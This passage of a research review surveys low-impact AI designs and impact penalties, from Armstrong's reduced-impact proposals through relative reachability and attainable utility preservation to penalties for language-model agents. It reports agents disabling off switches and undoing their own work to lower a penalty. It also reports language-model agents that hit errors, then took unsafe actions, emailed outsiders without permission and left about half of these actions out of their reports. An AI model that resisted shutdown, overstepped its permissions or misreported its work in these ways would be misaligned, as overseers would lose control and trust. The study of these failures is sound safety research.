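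Armstrong's ban on anthropic reasoning (reasoning from one's own existence) is supposed to prevent this, because the AI has to calculate both probabilities from B. Before the AI started, a blocked signal was unlikely but possible.

The numerator and denominator of the ratio must be computed from the same information. Suppose a volcano erupts a week after the AI starts, for unrelated reasons. If the AI used its latest knowledge to forecast the world in which it runs and B to forecast the baseline, the eruption would look like one of its effects. If it uses B for both, and the eruption has a probability of 1% given B, the factor of 0.01 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out.

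Ignoring what one knows may be harder than the formula suggests, at least for language models. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 520 yes-or-no decisions about people of stated race and gender, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared these answers with the same models' answers when the descriptions left out race and gender. On a log-odds scale, GPT-4.1's two sets of answers differed by 3.85 on average. When the researchers told it the person's race and gender but asked it to estimate what it would have decided without knowing them, the difference from its answers without that information grew to 9.24. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the difference grew from 1.34 to 5.46.

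Showing a model the answer of a copy that actually lacked the information did work. Both models mostly deferred to their blind copies, and their answers were closer to the blind ones than they were with no instruction. The models are old, and the task was much narrower than forecasting the world. Still, the result suggests that Armstrong's ban could be enforced by getting the baseline forecast from a copy of the forecasting module that has only B. This brings back a second system, but that system only makes forecasts and doesn't need its own goals.

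The design must also specify whether the AI treats a blocked signal as evidence or as a cause. Armstrong and Levinstein use conditional probabilities, which treat it as evidence. This is harmless only if the signal fails purely by chance.

Whatever makes the unstable gas block a signal could easily affect the rest of the world too. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a hundred during a heatwave and one in a thousand otherwise, and the chance of a heatwave is 50%. A blocked signal then raises the probability of a heatwave to about 91%, while a signal that gets through leaves it at about 50%. If the investigator can later tell whether there was a heatwave, the AI's average ratio will be about 3 even if it does nothing. The AI could reduce this ratio by making the world look as though there had been a heatwave. On the causal reading, the AI supposes that somebody blocked the signal by hand,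 which is no evidence about the weather, so doing nothing has a ratio of 1. The causal reading is safer here, but it requires the AI to know what causes what as well as which events are correlated.

The problem of undefined probabilities also arises in recent work on AI systems that only make predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking such a system what would happen if its output had no influence, for example because somebody deleted it immediately. The paper warns that if this supposition contradicts the system's training data, any probability might appear valid. As a precaution, it proposes having a second instance of the system check whether revealing the answer would cause harm.

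### Planning in a deliberately altered world

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, offers a different answer to Armstrong's worry about specifying the past. Holtman uses causal models to specify what an agent should calculate, not to theorize about what would really have happened. For example, in a simple game, a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. To define a counterfactual version, the designer redraws the diagram of the game so that the red die has a six on every face, without needing to explain how the die came to be like that.

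An agent of this kind learns a model of the real world, and its designers alter that model to make a "planning world". The agent works out which action would be best in the planning world, then performs it in the real one. For instance, an emergency stop button may do nothing in the planning world. The agent then has no direct reason to protect itself from the button, although the real button still works.

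The same method could define the baseline for a self-counterfactual AI. The designers would take the AI's model of the world, set the AI's actions in it to null from a chosen time, and have the AI calculate R from the result. The AI would not need to imagine its own absence or even have a model of itself. If specifying the baseline was the main obstacle to Manfred's proposal, Holtman's method removes much of it. The modelled researchers might still react oddly to an inactive machine, but the designers can edit that part of the model too.

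Holtman's own agents have no penalty on impact. They ignore whatever the designers have edited out, but may still change everything else. They can also have indirect reasons to do what the edit was meant to discourage. For example, an agent that decides it can make more paperclips by threatening people may find that the threats work better if it first blocks access to the button.

Optimising for an imaginary world can also make the real one worse. In the 2013 discussion, Manfred gave an example in which the designers somehow join the inside of the AI's box to an imaginary outside world that can't communicate with it. The AI maximises twice the expected u in this patchwork world minus the expected u in the real one, so that it gains nothing from exploiting the real outside world. If it makes its paperclip in both, it scores 2 − 1 = 1. If it also arranges for a meteor to hit the box in the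 real world, it scores almost 2.

It is harder to learn a model in which the edit works. Holtman describes a model that includes the AI's own hardware and has this modelled hardware control the modelled motors. Such a model could fit every past observation, because the real hardware always determined what the AI did. But setting the action to null would change nothing, since the modelled hardware would still control the motors. The baseline would then contain all the AI's effects, and R would be zero for every plan. Holtman expects that taking some random actions during learning and preferring simpler models will usually produce a model that responds properly to the edit.

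Data about the baseline may also be scarce. In Holtman's design for an oracle, the people in the planning world always see a blank screen, and the oracle gives the answer that would best predict events in that case. In reality, people nearly always see an answer, so the oracle has few examples of the blank-screen case to learn from. An earlier design by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke provides some by occasionally erasing the answer at random.

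Even if designers can define the baseline without the chance event, keeping it would let them check the AI's baseline forecasts against what actually happens when the AI never runs. If a wire fails once in a thousand times and people start such AIs 10,000 times, they will have about ten cases to check, which is a small sample.

### Agents that predict themselves

To calculate the other half of R, the future in which the AI runs, the AI must predict its own behaviour. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked language models whether a change to a prompt would change their answers, then tested both versions. In one arithmetic problem, a short misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both had predicted no change. Reinforcement learning improved self-prediction overall in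 three families of open-weight models, though the improvement may not have come from special access to their own workings. An AI that mispredicts its own behaviour could underestimate its impact.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) gives a mathematical account of agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Standard theory separates an agent from its environment, but these agents treat themselves as part of the universe they are uncertain about. This lets them reason about other agents that run similar programs. For a self-counterfactual AI, it raises the question of whether "I never ran" refers to one machine or to every copy of the program. With the activation wire, it refers to one machine, because blocking the signal stops only that machine, but with the resistor the designers would have to specify which they mean.

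An agent can more easily compare its situation with one in which it made a different choice than with one in which it never ran. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses the first kind of comparison to make an agent accept shutdown and other changes to its goal. The agent predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused all such changes. Its reward is that prediction, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Suppose walking straight to a target is worth 10, but only 9 if the agent first disables the shutdown signal. With a bonus of 0.1, the best choice is to walk straight there and accept shutdown, for a reward of 10.1. The method worked in simple simulated grids where standard training produced agents that resisted. Designers can test the prediction because the agent can actually refuse a change, but they can't have an agent try out never having run.

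Designers could also take the forecasts away from the AI whose penalty depends on them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed dataset and never rewarding it for what happens after people use its predictions. They prove that such a predictor is unlikely to be dangerous, under certain assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous predictors are. The surrounding system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm too far above what they would be if the system gave no answer. The reckless plan, which raised the probability of a takeover from 0.001 to 0.011, would raise the log-odds by about 2.4. This check covers only harms that somebody has specified, so it doesn't replace a general penalty on impact. But a predictor of this kind could supply both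 forecasts for R, and it would have no incentive to make them match.

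## Penalising changes in what an agent could do

Both designs so far need forecasts of the whole future with and without the AI, which nobody can compute. From 2018 onwards, researchers tried a smaller comparison. They measured how an action changes which situations the agent could still bring about afterwards, or how well it could still pursue other goals. Smashing a vase rules out every future in which somebody puts flowers in it, so it counts as a loss of ability even if nobody has told the agent that vases matter. A program can calculate this kind of penalty exactly in a small enough world, so researchers could build agents with such a penalty and observe their behaviour.

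The work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number the designers attach to results, such as 1 for reaching a goal, and takes the place of u. At each step the world is in one of a fixed set of states, and the agent's action leads to the next state. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward two steps away counts 0.81 times as much as the same reward now.

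### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared how easily an agent can get to every possible state. Write reach(s, x) for how easily an agent in state s can get to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks by a factor of γ for each step needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The relative reachability penalty is then

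R = (1/N) Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, b is the baseline state, and the sum covers all N states x. The formula counts losses and ignores gains.

A robot starts at the top left of a two-by-two grid and has to get to the bottom right. A vase stands at the top right, and the robot breaks it permanently by moving onto that square. This world has seven states: three with the vase intact, since the robot can be on any square but the vase's, and four with the vase broken. Without discounting, reach is either 1 or 0. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all seven states. If it moves right, it loses the three states with an intact vase, and R is 3/7, or about 0.43. If it moves down, it loses none, and R is 0. Both routes take two moves, so any weight μ above zero makes the robot go around the vase. With a discount factor of 0.9, R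 is 0.39 for moving right and 0.06 for moving down, because moving down takes the robot further from some states.

An older measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, so any irreversible action received the maximum penalty, whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed the effect in a gridworld, a simple world laid out in squares, where a box blocks the agent's path. The agent can push the box to the right or take a shorter route and wedge it in a corner. It can't exactly undo either push. A box in the corner is stuck, and if the agent pushes the box back from the right, it ends up on the wrong side of the box. Agents with the older penalty therefore took the shorter route every time. Agents with relative reachability pushed the box to the right, because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

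### Asking how well the agent could pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. The agent doesn't pursue these other goals, but it pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue them:

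R = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal optimally. ∅ is the null action. Dividing by the second sum makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals in the four-square room. One gives a point for every step the vase is intact, and the other for every step the robot spends at the bottom left. The discount factor is again 0.9.

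| | Do nothing | Move onto the vase | Move down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable points, vase intact | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Attainable points, bottom left | 8.1 | 7.29 | 9 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 9.81 | 0.9 |
| R | 0 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

Moving down carries a small penalty even though the robot loses nothing, because the move brings it closer to the bottom left and this formula also counts gains. Turner and colleagues wanted to count gains in order to discourage agents from preventing their own shutdown. An agent about to be switched off can earn nothing more under almost any goal, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it could achieve. A penalty on losses alone would not penalise that increase.

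The auxiliary goals were generated at random, with no attempt to include the designers' real wishes. The reasoning was that an action that affects an agent's ability to pursue one goal tends to affect its ability to pursue others. Spilled paint, for example, gets in the way of every goal that involves a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore probably also preserve its ability to pursue the right one, so the designers can correct a badly chosen reward before the damage is permanent.

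The penalty is small for anything the agent can easily undo. In a later paper, Turner and two colleagues proved a bound on the penalty. With auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.97, if the agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most five steps, moving between them changes an attainable value by at most 4.7, out of a possible 33.

Relative reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility preservation, with one auxiliary goal for each state. It takes much more computation because it needs a reachability value for every pair of states, and a world with 1,000 states has a million pairs. Attainable utility preservation needs only one learned function for each auxiliary goal.

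### How each baseline goes wrong

Either penalty needs a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues built small worlds to show what happens with each choice.

The starting-state baseline gave agents the expected motive to interfere with other people. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person. The agent has to get to a goal square and can get there equally fast whether or not it touches the sushi. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and under this baseline it is penalised for the loss. Agents that combined this baseline with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the plate off the belt. With either of the other two baselines, they left it alone.

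If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent can have a reason to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. In another environment, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a departure from it, and the agent is penalised on every later step. Agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, except when the penalty was relative reachability without discounting and with only losses counted. Lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so that version did not penalise it, and the agent had no reason to put the vase back.

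This matters for the older designs too, since the nested and self-counterfactual baselines are both worlds in which the AI never ran.

Turner and colleagues introduced a third baseline to prevent offsetting. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing for that one step, taking everything it has already done as given. The agent is penalised for rescuing the vase only once, when it does so. After that, the baseline includes an intact vase, so the agent gains no advantage by putting it back on the belt.

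This baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables the off switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal gives one point for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now gives an attainable value of 250. Doing nothing now gives 249, because an agent pursuing that goal would disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is 1, although the difference between staying on forever and being shut down is about 250.

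The usual fix is to simulate what happens if the agent keeps doing nothing after each of the two options, and compare the later results. This catches the off-switch case, because the agent is still running in one simulation and not in the other. It also catches an agent that puts a vase on a moving belt and walks away. But it requires a world model good enough for these simulations.

Even with this repair, an agent may have no reason to prevent damage that its earlier action will cause, as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows. For example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts this, so the agent is penalised for opening the door, but it has to open it anyway. Once the door is open, the penalty treats the broken vase as the default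 outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. It would have a reason to close the door if the penalty instead compared outcomes with a world in which the agent never acted.

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both return the world to what it would have been, so one baseline encourages both acts and the other encourages neither. People want only the first, because they wanted the vase rescued and didn't want it blown over, and no choice of baseline contains that information.

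A harmful null action can also hide side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car that would crash if the agent did nothing. The agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested seven agents in five gridworlds in 2019. Each gridworld had a goal worth 1 and a side effect worth −2, but the agents could not see the −2. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. All the agents with penalties except the relative reachability agent used 30 random auxiliary goals.

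| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, one-step baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same, without a model of the world | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| The same, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
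| The same, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| The same, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Only one version passed every test, and it had a perfect model of its world. The table doesn't show that goals are a better measure than states, because the agent with relative reachability also had a different baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their choices on both points. Krakovna and colleagues' results give this limited support, since both penalties did well in the sushi, vase and box worlds with the one-step baseline.

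It was more surprising that the method needed only five auxiliary goals. If abilities were unrelated, designers would have to generate an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't wedge the crate in a corner". The weight μ had a predictable effect. Finishing the task ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and made the penalty R equal to 1. The reward for finishing was therefore 1 − μ, so the agent never finished when μ was above 1.

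### SafeLife

These worlds had a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. SafeLife, a set of test worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, has billions of states, and living patterns in it can keep changing on their own. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), who introduced it in *SafeLife 1.0*, thought attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could use it in worlds this large.

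Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the approach the following year in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Their agents earned rewards for making grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Green cells had no effect on the reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final green patterns with what they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

Learning 30 random goals in such a world would take far too long, so they used one. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into a single number. That number, which has no obvious meaning, became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning how well it could pursue it, and 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty, while the weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers compared it with an agent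 that had the same learning algorithm and no penalty:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells, few green cells | slightly higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Make grey cells, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Make grey cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |

Of the three other agents tested, one used a different learning algorithm without a penalty, and another replaced the neural network with a random formula and usually did worse. The third was penalised for every cell that differed from its starting state. It disturbed fewer green cells than attainable utility preservation in two of the three tasks where nothing moved by itself, but it earned less reward. In the task where cells appeared at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward, which again shows the weakness of a starting-state baseline.

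The results are good evidence that a penalty on abilities can work outside toy worlds, but the penalty did not work reliably. When the researchers repeated the first task in a wider search over settings, the same settings left just over half the side effects instead of 28%. Using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, although more goals had helped in the gridworlds, and the researchers did not know why. They mostly tested agents in the worlds where the agents had trained, and side effects tended to increase as the number of worlds grew. With a final weight of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and with larger weights it stopped moving. An agent may also affect distant things, or build another agent that does the damage, without changing its own abilities.

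In a note added to a blog post also called *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner has since rejected part of the thinking behind the work, and now regards it as a misconception that reward functions specify an agent's goals. On this view, reward only determines how strongly each experience changes the AI during training. If so, training an agent with the score u − μR might not produce an agent whose goal is to maximise u − μR. The nested and self-counterfactual designs assume an agent with that goal.

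### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later. Besides the reward for its current task, the agent gets a bonus for how quickly it could complete an unknown future task, averaged over every state it might be asked to bring about. On its own, this bonus encourages interference. Some possible tasks involve the sushi, so the agent has a reason to stop the person from eating it.

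To prevent this, the researchers added an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far. If the real agent needs n steps to complete a future task and the imaginary one needs m, the bonus for that task is γ raised to the larger of n and m. If the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, the imaginary agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the bonus for that task is zero whatever the real agent does. The researchers proved that, in worlds without chance events, an agent with no current task can't increase its total bonus by departing from the default.

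They measured the average number of side effects per episode, or the average number of interferences in the sushi world. The last two worlds contain boxes and coins. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the task itself requires irreversible actions.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
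| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with imaginary agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with imaginary agent, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked perfectly in small worlds but could not handle larger ones. The neural network could handle three boxes, but the agent still misplaced about one per episode.

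The vase in these tests stands in the agent's path, and no test has one that the agent must rescue. This omission is significant because the method compares the agent with one that never acted. The researchers note that in worlds without chance events, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability, which led to offsetting with the same baseline in 2018.

### Recent versions

Researchers still use these ideas, mostly as parts of larger designs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, for example, adapts attainable utility preservation for its low-impact term. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar formula, but the penalty it subtracts from the expected outcome is a weighted rate of harm, measured against a reference action. For instance, surgery early in an illness may leave some patients worse off than a milder treatment would. A rate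 of harm is easier to interpret than a change in abilities, but somebody has to define the outcome that counts as harm.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, found a case in which a penalty on its own does harm. Their gridworlds are based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent must reach a goal, and its penalty compares each action with one step of inaction, using random rewards. When an empty vat stood in the way, 4% of vats stayed intact without the penalty and more than 99% with it. When there was a person in the vat, the agent rescued them in 99% of episodes without the penalty and 0.3% with it. The agent without the penalty made these rescues only because smashing the vat was the quickest way through.

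Tong and colleagues solved this by adding a second term, in which the agent imagines itself in the trapped person's place and values what that person could do. With both terms, the agent rescued the person in 99.8% of episodes and still left empty vats alone when it could. However, the second term gives the agent a specific reason to care about people, which a general penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

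### Side effects of language-model agents

Most agents in use today are language models with access to files, programs and the web. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested how these agents respond to ordinary errors. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching a dataset, and simulated seven kinds of error, including missing files, refused permissions and websites that limited requests. Nobody was trying to attack or mislead the agents.

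In 1,297 (65%) of 2,000 runs with an error, the agent did or planned at least one thing that the researchers classed as unsafe and of medium or high severity. The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports. In 406 successful runs without an error, the researchers found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. In one run, a website refused repeated requests for a dataset. The agent looked for ways around the limit, found the owner's CV, and sent the owner an unsolicited email asking for the file.

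The figure includes false reports and snooping, which may change very little in the world, so not all of it is impact as the formulas define it. The researchers tested GPT-5 the most, and counted 192 instances in which it contacted outsiders without permission or planned to, but only 13 in which it changed access controls. An ability-based penalty would probably miss many of the cases that matter here. Deleting a file removes states that the agent could have reached, but reading somebody's private file or writing to a stranger leaves its abilities almost unchanged.

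Greater capability did not help. Five of the 13 types of behaviour became steadily more common from older to newer GPT models and from smaller to larger ones, and having GPT-5 think for longer did not reduce the overall rate. In a preliminary analysis, stopping any run that took unusually many steps prevented unsafe behaviour only by making the agents much less useful.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, used rules instead of a penalty. They labelled each of an agent's tools as pure calculation, reading, writing or destructive. Destructive tools delete data, reach other people or move money, so sending an email counts as destructive even though it only adds a message to a mailbox. The agent must get the user's confirmation before using a destructive tool, and a program can check this from a record of the run. Before extra training, a small open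 model made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation in one set of tests. Training taught it to ask first with familiar tools, but this carried over only partly to new ones.

Developers already publish labels of this kind. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets tool providers mark their tools as read-only or destructive. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, these labels are advisory under the standard, and a survey of 98,291 tools found them widespread but too coarse to show what a call would do.

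The agents in these two studies rely on their training and on instructions in words, and none of them computes a formal impact penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) does use such a penalty with language models, but a separate rule computes it, not the agent. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. Smaller models rate the same actions and a safe default. For each action, the rule adds up how far the smaller models' ratings differ from their ratings of the default, multiplies this sum by a weight, and subtracts it from the agent's own rating. It then picks the action with the highest result. The formula comes from attainable utility preservation, but uses other models' ratings in place of the agent's abilities.

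If the target is one violation in ten steps, the weight automatically rises by 0.09 after a violation and falls by 0.01 after a clean step, so nine clean steps cancel one violation. In a text adventure game, the agent broke an ethical rule on 21.5% of steps without the penalty and on 10.9% with this target, while its reward fell from 54 to 49. With a target of 5%, it broke one on 6.2% of steps and its reward fell to 39.5. The smaller models rated things like honesty and harm, and the safe default was the option that broke the fewest rules, so the method already included a list of what is bad.

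Overman and Bayati also compared it with ordinary attainable utility preservation in a gridworld where wildlife is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. With a fixed weight, the agent did more harm in summer, 88 animals against 61, and stood still for up to 33 steps at a time in winter. An adjustable weight earned more reward overall, 70 against 62, at about the same rate of violations. This is a practical way to choose μ, which Armstrong and Levinstein feared might have only a narrow range of workable values. But the weight rises only after somebody has observed a violation. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes the method less suitable for very rare catastrophes, and a takeover by a powerful AI would be one of those.

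## Can the difference between two futures be measured without a theory of value?

The nested and self-counterfactual designs both produce two forecasts, one for a world in which the AI runs (X) and one for a world in which it doesn't (¬X). Both designs then need a way to turn the two forecasts into a single number, the penalty R. Armstrong and Levinstein propose four ways to calculate it: grouping worlds by a huge number of variables, checking how much X matters to many utility functions, testing whether the AI is detectable, and comparing the shapes of the two forecasts. They wanted R to be high for a takeover and low for making a paperclip, without anyone having to write down what makes a takeover bad. None of the four methods quite achieves this, and their failures suggest how much of human values a penalty has to contain.

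### Grouping worlds by billions of variables

Comparing worlds in complete detail is useless, because a complete description includes whether the AI ran. Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is coarse-graining, which means grouping together all the worlds that agree on a chosen list of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values is a cell, and two worlds in the same cell count as the same world. Writing V for a cell, the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

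R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" suggests that constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions or even billions of variables, but the list can be crude. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates them. A stock exchange's "closing numbers" can be defined as the signal on one particular wire, even if in some worlds the exchange no longer exists and the wire carries noise. The designers do have to avoid variables that are too close to the AI. Its own electricity consumption would reveal whether it had run, but its share of a whole county's consumption would probably be too small to detect.

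Armstrong and Levinstein hope that no AI could gain much power without disturbing some variable on the list. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables (30 yes-or-no variables make more than a billion cells), so they expect that lengthening the list would quickly make it harder to circumvent.

The formula becomes less sensitive as the number of cells grows. Suppose that without the AI the world will end up in one of a million equally likely cells, and that with the AI it will end up in one of a million completely different cells. No cell's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is 0.000001, even though the two futures have nothing in common. A takeover that left the world in one predictable state would have an R close to 1, but one that left stock prices and everything else on the list to chance would have an R close to 0. An AI with this penalty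 could therefore lower it by setting those variables with a random number generator.

Adding up the differences, as Armstrong did in 2013, solves this problem, because two million tiny differences add up to 2. Another solution is to compare the variables one at a time. Naiff and Goel's restatement of the measure defines R as the expected size of the largest change in any variable, which extra variables can't dilute. But the designers then need a common scale. They have to decide how many points on the Shanghai index matter as much as one millibar of pressure in Dhaka, so the list is no longer crude.

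In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong also warned that an AI might be able to hack all the measurements. The cells might also group together worlds that people would find very different, or separate worlds that people would find virtually identical. Adding variables makes a catastrophe less likely to share a cell with an ordinary day, but it also makes two ordinary days more likely to fall into different cells.

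### Small chances of enormous harm

The usual way to compare two probability distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each outcome is under P than under Q, and averages these logarithms using the probabilities in P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q).

If P allows an outcome that Q rules out, the formula divides by zero and the result is infinite. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that this always happens here, because X has a probability of 1 in one forecast and 0 in the other. The divergence is infinite in both directions whatever the AI does, so a penalty based on it can't rank plans. They suggest a bounded measure instead, perhaps a Bregman divergence, but leave open whether it would work. Coarse-graining can also remove the infinity, as long as the variables don't reveal X and every cell that is possible with the AI is also possible without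 it.

The four kinds of future from the earlier example show how much the choice of formula matters. The modest plan moves one percentage point of probability from steady growth to rapid growth, the reckless plan moves the same amount from steady growth to takeover, and the world-seizing plan makes a takeover 99% likely. The last column covers the two futures spread over separate sets of a million cells.

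| Measure | Modest | Reckless | World-seizing | No shared cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.989 | 0.000001 |
| Sum of differences | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.978 | 2 |
| Sum of squared differences | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 1.35 | 0.000002 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.0003 | 0.016 | 6.8 | infinite |
| Average likelihood ratio | 1.0005 | 1.10 | 980 | infinite |

The sum of squared differences is a simple example of a bounded Bregman divergence. Like the largest difference and the plain sum, it has the weakness that Manfred pointed out. All three formulas give the reckless plan the same penalty as the modest one because they measure how much probability moves but not how bad the new outcomes are.

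The Kullback-Leibler divergence and the likelihood ratio distinguish the two plans only because a takeover was initially rare. If a takeover already had a 30% chance, moving one percentage point to it from steady growth would give an average ratio of 1.0005, the same as for the modest plan. The AI would therefore have little reason to avoid increasing the chance of a catastrophe that was already likely.

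The ratio is also too sensitive to exotic events. If a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of causing something that has a one-in-a-trillion chance under the baseline, the average ratio rises by 1, ten times as much as for the reckless plan. Yudkowsky warns in his Arbital article that a penalty must not grow faster than the probability of incurring it shrinks, but the ratio has no safeguard against this.

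Armstrong and Levinstein's largest-difference formula can't exceed 1, although they say that R has no upper bound. This discrepancy matters less because u is bounded too. With μ at 10, the penalty on the world-seizing plan is 9.89, and the plan can gain at most 1 in u.

Armstrong did not think it was a mistake for the penalty to ignore severity. In the discussion under *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, he wrote that "R doesn't measure whether the world differs vastly or only a little bit". It measures how far the AI's expectations change, so a paperclip could get as large a penalty as a takeover. If the paperclip survived on a table and the cells recorded it, the AI could be certain of the difference, and the sum would be 2, as it would for a takeover. Only the explosion and the gas prevent this in the 2013 thought experiment.

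### Comparing only the shapes

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider comparing only the shapes of the two forecasts, ignoring which future is which. With no AI, or a low-impact one, the probabilities should be spread across many different futures. A powerful, unrestrained AI would concentrate them on the few futures that suit its goal. R could therefore compare the averages, the spreads, and the number and height of the peaks, without anyone having to choose variables.

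In the example of the four futures, suppose a plan swaps two of the probabilities, so that the chance of a takeover rises from 0.1% to 50% and the chance of steady growth falls from 50% to 0.1%. The list of probabilities is still 0.5, 0.3, 0.199 and 0.001, so the highest peak and the overall uncertainty do not change. A penalty that used only these features would be zero. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an AI could produce a forecast with the right shape for a world it had optimised for its own goal. They hope that a sufficiently thorough statistical description would prevent this, but no description of the probabilities alone can detect a swap.

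Averages and spreads could detect the difference between two futures, because they depend on how far apart the futures are. But someone has to decide how far a takeover is from steady growth. Armstrong and Levinstein would like the statistics to stay similar under many natural ways of measuring that distance, but someone would also have to decide which ways are natural.

Armstrong's 2012 post includes a measure based on information, which compares descriptions of the future with and without the AI. The two futures should be about equally hard to describe, and a description of one should need little added to describe the other. He noticed that the shortest description of the future with the AI might be the AI's own source code plus the fact that it ran. He therefore suggested requiring much shorter descriptions, even if they lost some detail.

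### The sign of the detection formula

In the detection test, an investigator looks for traces of the AI 50 years later. As printed, Armstrong and Levinstein's R is the share of the data needed to detect the AI, so it rewards the AI for being conspicuous.

Suppose that 0.1% of the data would expose a takeover, while exposing a paperclip would take 90%. With the same values of u as before and μ set at 1, the scores are:

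| Plan | Expected u | Share of data needed | Score as printed | Score with R = 1 − share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a paperclip or two | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Take over the world | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.9989 | 0.0009 |

As printed, the formula makes the AI choose the takeover, but subtracting the share from 1 reverses the ranking. If the investigator never detects the AI, there is no smallest share, so the designers also need a rule for that case, and the natural choice is R = 0.

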